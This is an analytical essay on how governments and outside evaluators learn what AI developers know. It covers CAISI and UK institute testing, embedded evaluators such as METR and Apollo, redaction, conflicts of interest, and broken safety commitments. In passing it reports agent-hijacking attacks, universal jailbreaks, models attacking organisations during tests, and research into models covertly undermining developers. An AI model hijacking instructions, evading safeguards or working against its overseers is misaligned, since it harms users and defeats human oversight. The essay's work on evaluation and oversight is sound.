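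Inspectors in the older industries also used standards that the inspected company had not set. An auditor in Gujarat compared a reading with a legal limit, whereas an AI evaluator under California's law would often compare a developer's conduct with its own safety plan. A company could pass that check and still have a dangerous model, just as the 737 MAX could meet the regulations and still crash.

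AI should be easier to check than an aircraft in one respect. A regulator with a copy of an AI model could run it through thousands of simulated emergencies and repeat any test with a suspicious result, while the FAA can't crash a thousand airliners to see what goes wrong. The developer would have to give the regulator the model and enough information to tell whether the copy behaves like the version in use.

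## What outsiders with access to AI developers have found

Britain and the United States have tested frontier models in government laboratories for about three years, so there is some evidence on whether a state can learn what developers know without accepting their conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute has the larger programme. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December of that year it had tested more than 30 models. The American body, CAISI, began with much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

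### Faults that government testers found

In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer on someone's behalf. CAISI's engineers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other defences. When they combined the flaws with a way to hijack the agent's instructions, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one working day.

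The British testers concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The company gave them unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some protections removed, and the testers sent back more than a dozen reports on ways around the safeguards. Anthropic gave both governments early versions of its own safeguards and redesigned part of the system because of one weakness they found. The companies published these accounts themselves and may have picked cases that reflected well on everyone, though they had little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

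In December 2025 the British institute reported finding a "universal jailbreak" in every system it had tested. Such a method gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Finding one took the institute's experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The safeguards were therefore improving quickly but still failing, and a government would not have learned this from a company's statement that its model had passed its safety tests.

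Government testers depend on developers for early access. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, that several leading companies had still not let the British institute test their models before release. Access has since improved, but companies still decide whether to grant it. Government testing can also cause damage. Models attacked real organisations during some of the British tests, so public laboratories need secure test environments as much as developers do.

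CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Governments can also have a stake in the results of such tests. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, presented these as proof of American leadership.

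### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a nearly finished model leaves out much of what its developer knows. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, which arose long before any release, as an example. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that the danger depends on a company's procedures as well as its models. A tester who sees only the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

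Some developers had already given outsiders more access. For the pilot study of "rogue deployments" in early 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw "chains of thought", the text in which models reason before they answer. In September, Anthropic promised to go beyond occasional studies and host embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

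Anthropic's arrangement started first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. The company gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information from its reports but cannot veto their publication, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

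A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so and whether its findings depended on it |
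| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions; it must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, with test and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
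| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI to analyse models with Goodfire's own tools | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some of them |

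Critics thought OpenAI had promised much more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule is likely to deter the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, those who would say things their managers wouldn't like.

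The rule on confirming employees' statements has a similar effect. Suppose an engineer informally mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the records or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If neither happened, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not tell readers that the monitor had been off.

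OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. OpenAI is right about the standards, and a company with valuable secrets has sound reasons to control outsiders' access. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

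The evaluators have been open about the limits on their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published on 4 December. That restriction is serious because Apollo wants to know whether training ever rewards a model for undermining its developers, and a clean result from one stage of one model's training would not show what happened in all the others.

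In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the evaluators are credible, their questions matter, and OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Even limited access can be useful. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and the company made changes.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best test so far of what embedded access adds concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, their abilities could improve faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

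METR also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. At that rate, a year's work would take about six months and three days. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but most readers would have thought the company was further from a speed-up of two than it was.

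In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR reached this view by reading Anthropic's evidence and interpreting it differently from the company. A government that relies on the developer's summary would miss this kind of judgement.

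In the spring, METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR would probably have disagreed with the company based only on the evidence in the original report. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. METR had no power to block anything, but its review still led Anthropic to improve its case.

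But the public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's newer findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

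Redaction had mattered much less in METR's study of four companies at the start of the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The autumn assessment dealt with how Anthropic does its research, which competitors would like to know. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information protects Anthropic's profits, but it also addresses a reasonable safety concern for anyone who thinks the race is moving too fast.

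A government could resolve much of this conflict by receiving the full evidence in confidence, as tax inspectors and bank examiners already do. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members don't answer to the public.

Sharing secrets with outsiders also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried unsuccessfully in May to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information and called both events near-misses. Secrets kept inside the companies are not especially safe either. EconoTimes noted a Financial Times report in early December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems were highly vulnerable to hackers working for foreign states.

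### Pay, independence and legal force

Dave Karpf, who doubts that bank examiners are a good model for AI, thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after its accounts turned out to be badly misleading. Karpf argues that when large sums are involved and no government enforces the rules, the industry ends up controlling its monitors.

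The comparison fits Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture better than its agreement with METR. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture could therefore lose an evaluation contract over a damaging report and be embarrassed in front of clients who use the same technology. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better and says neither exists yet. Six companies agreed on an accord in September, so they could presumably also agree on a common fund.

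METR and Transluce have no such contracts. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raises money from donors and acknowledges that the companies give it free access and model usage. Both groups need access to frontier models, which only a handful of companies own, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies even without being paid.

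Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. That suggests some independence, but a possible sale of that size is a larger temptation than any salary.

Before METR's embedded team started work, SE Gyges, a writer whom Karpf quotes, argued that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

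METR's record since then weakens part of the charge about independence. Days after Anthropic's shares went on sale, METR published a finding that Anthropic may have passed a warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. NPR reported that METR's work prompted calls for new regulation. Anthropic also says evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine, and OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods. These measures address individuals' financial interests but not the social ties between evaluators and developers, who belong to a small community and have often worked together.

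The objection about staffing is harder to answer, because six people cannot follow the work of a company with thousands of employees and many more AI agents. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on the Accenture partnership, or 40 times as much. Most of the money for embedded evaluation may therefore go to the arrangement with the clearest conflict of interest.

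The point about authority remains unanswered. No American law requires either company to keep its evaluators. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for. Transluce can publish what OpenAI refused, but embarrassment is a mild penalty when a launch is worth billions. No one has yet seen what happens when an evaluator reaches a conclusion that would stop such a launch. In all the early cases, METR agreed that the immediate risk was low, so they provide little evidence of how a company would treat its evaluators under real pressure.

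Amodei accepts that evaluators need a legal basis, which his November outline for legislation would give them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) prefers a tougher remedy. Companies would be liable when their products hack websites, and strict enforcement would make them slow down on their own. Liability suits an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where a victim can sue, but it does much less about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. A court would also need evidence from inside the company, which embedded evaluators might be the only outsiders to have seen.

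### Whether developers keep their promises

A government that defers to developers relies on their conduct as well as their knowledge. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test models, report on their abilities and protect them from theft. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that eventually signed against these commitments. The average score was just over half of the possible points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

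The researchers could score only what the companies had made public, so a company that protected its models well but did not say so publicly would have received no credit. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to disclose little. The low scores still mean that, two years after the companies made their promises, outsiders could not confirm whether they had kept many of them.

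There is clearer evidence on whether companies kept other promises. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported the next year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never received anything close to that. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment made at a summit in Seoul by releasing a version of its Gemini model weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and a company can publish late without breaking a promise of transparency that has no deadline.

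Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it openly withdrew a unilateral commitment it had held since 2023 to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports, and METR has been reviewing those reports.

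Kaplan's explanation may be right, and it is consistent with the argument that acting alone can backfire. But the company also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and won praise for it. A regulator relying on the pause as a safeguard would have lost it without being consulted.

Anthropic has since slowed down in a smaller way. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that the company would delay its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027 and wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for its own research. The delay is only weak evidence of sincerity, because it is short and outsiders can't tell when the run would otherwise have started.

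At OpenAI, the concern is that management had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it, as the New York Times report on dismissed safety warnings, cited by Basu, suggests. By contrast, OpenAI's own account of the July attack says that staff saw early signs of trouble but did not understand them. A company needs better experts if it failed to understand a warning, but if it understood and carried on, it needs someone able to overrule it. METR and Redwood's investigation couldn't determine which account is closer to the truth because it covered only one week in July, after the warnings.

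OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had helped investigate the attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI accused them of a serious breach of trust and said the firings were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The alleged breach was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three denied mishandling anything and warned OpenAI's safety committees that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before.

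Outsiders can't judge who is right about the documents. Whoever is right, employees who have watched three investigators lose their jobs will be more cautious about talking to Apollo or METR. Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from such conversations.

### Other ways to get the knowledge

A government could require Anthropic to hand over the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment. The European Commission already has such powers, and the United States briefly had something similar. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Congress has not repealed the Act.

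Compelled disclosure works best when officials know what to ask for. An agency that requests "all safety test results" may receive 50,000 pages and miss the one experiment that matters, or never learn of a test that the company chose not to run. Evaluators embedded in a company are better at working out what to ask for. If officials had the legal power to follow up, evaluators could tell them which documents to demand without publishing trade secrets themselves.

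Congress can also put executives under oath, which makes lying a crime. In April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies swore to a House committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents later showed that their companies had known otherwise for decades. The Justice Department investigated but never charged any of them with perjury. A statement about what someone believes is very hard to prove false, so a committee would do better to ask who at OpenAI read the warnings before July, when they read them, and what they did next.

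Governments can bring in knowledge quickly through secondment, in which an expert works for them temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. An engineer seconded from a developer would understand the redacted evidence at once, but would go back to a company with an interest in the result. A 1970 law lets American agencies avoid some of this conflict of interest by borrowing experts from universities and certain nonprofits, though those experts have usually seen less of how a frontier company works.

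Hiring permanent staff gives a government knowledge that no company can withdraw. Britain's institute has done this, partly by paying far more than the civil service normally does, with advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for technical staff. Most American federal employees are on a pay scale that stops just below $200,000, about half of what Karpf saw Anthropic offer for entry-level jobs. Raising that limit to $400,000 for 200 specialists would cost roughly $40 million a year in extra pay. That is much less than the developers plan to spend on evaluating themselves, but four times what Congress first allowed the whole American institute. Staff hired from developers will also know less about the newest models each year, so even a well-staffed agency would need continuing access.

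Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden from its evaluators as well as from the government. California's SB 53 also protects risk-assessment staff who report to a federal authority or the right people inside their company, but not those who tell an outside safety group, which is what OpenAI accused its three researchers of doing. Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office runs a confidential channel for them. Those protections are most useful where a law has been broken. An employee who believes a model is dangerous may have nothing illegal to report if the company has fully followed its own safety plan.
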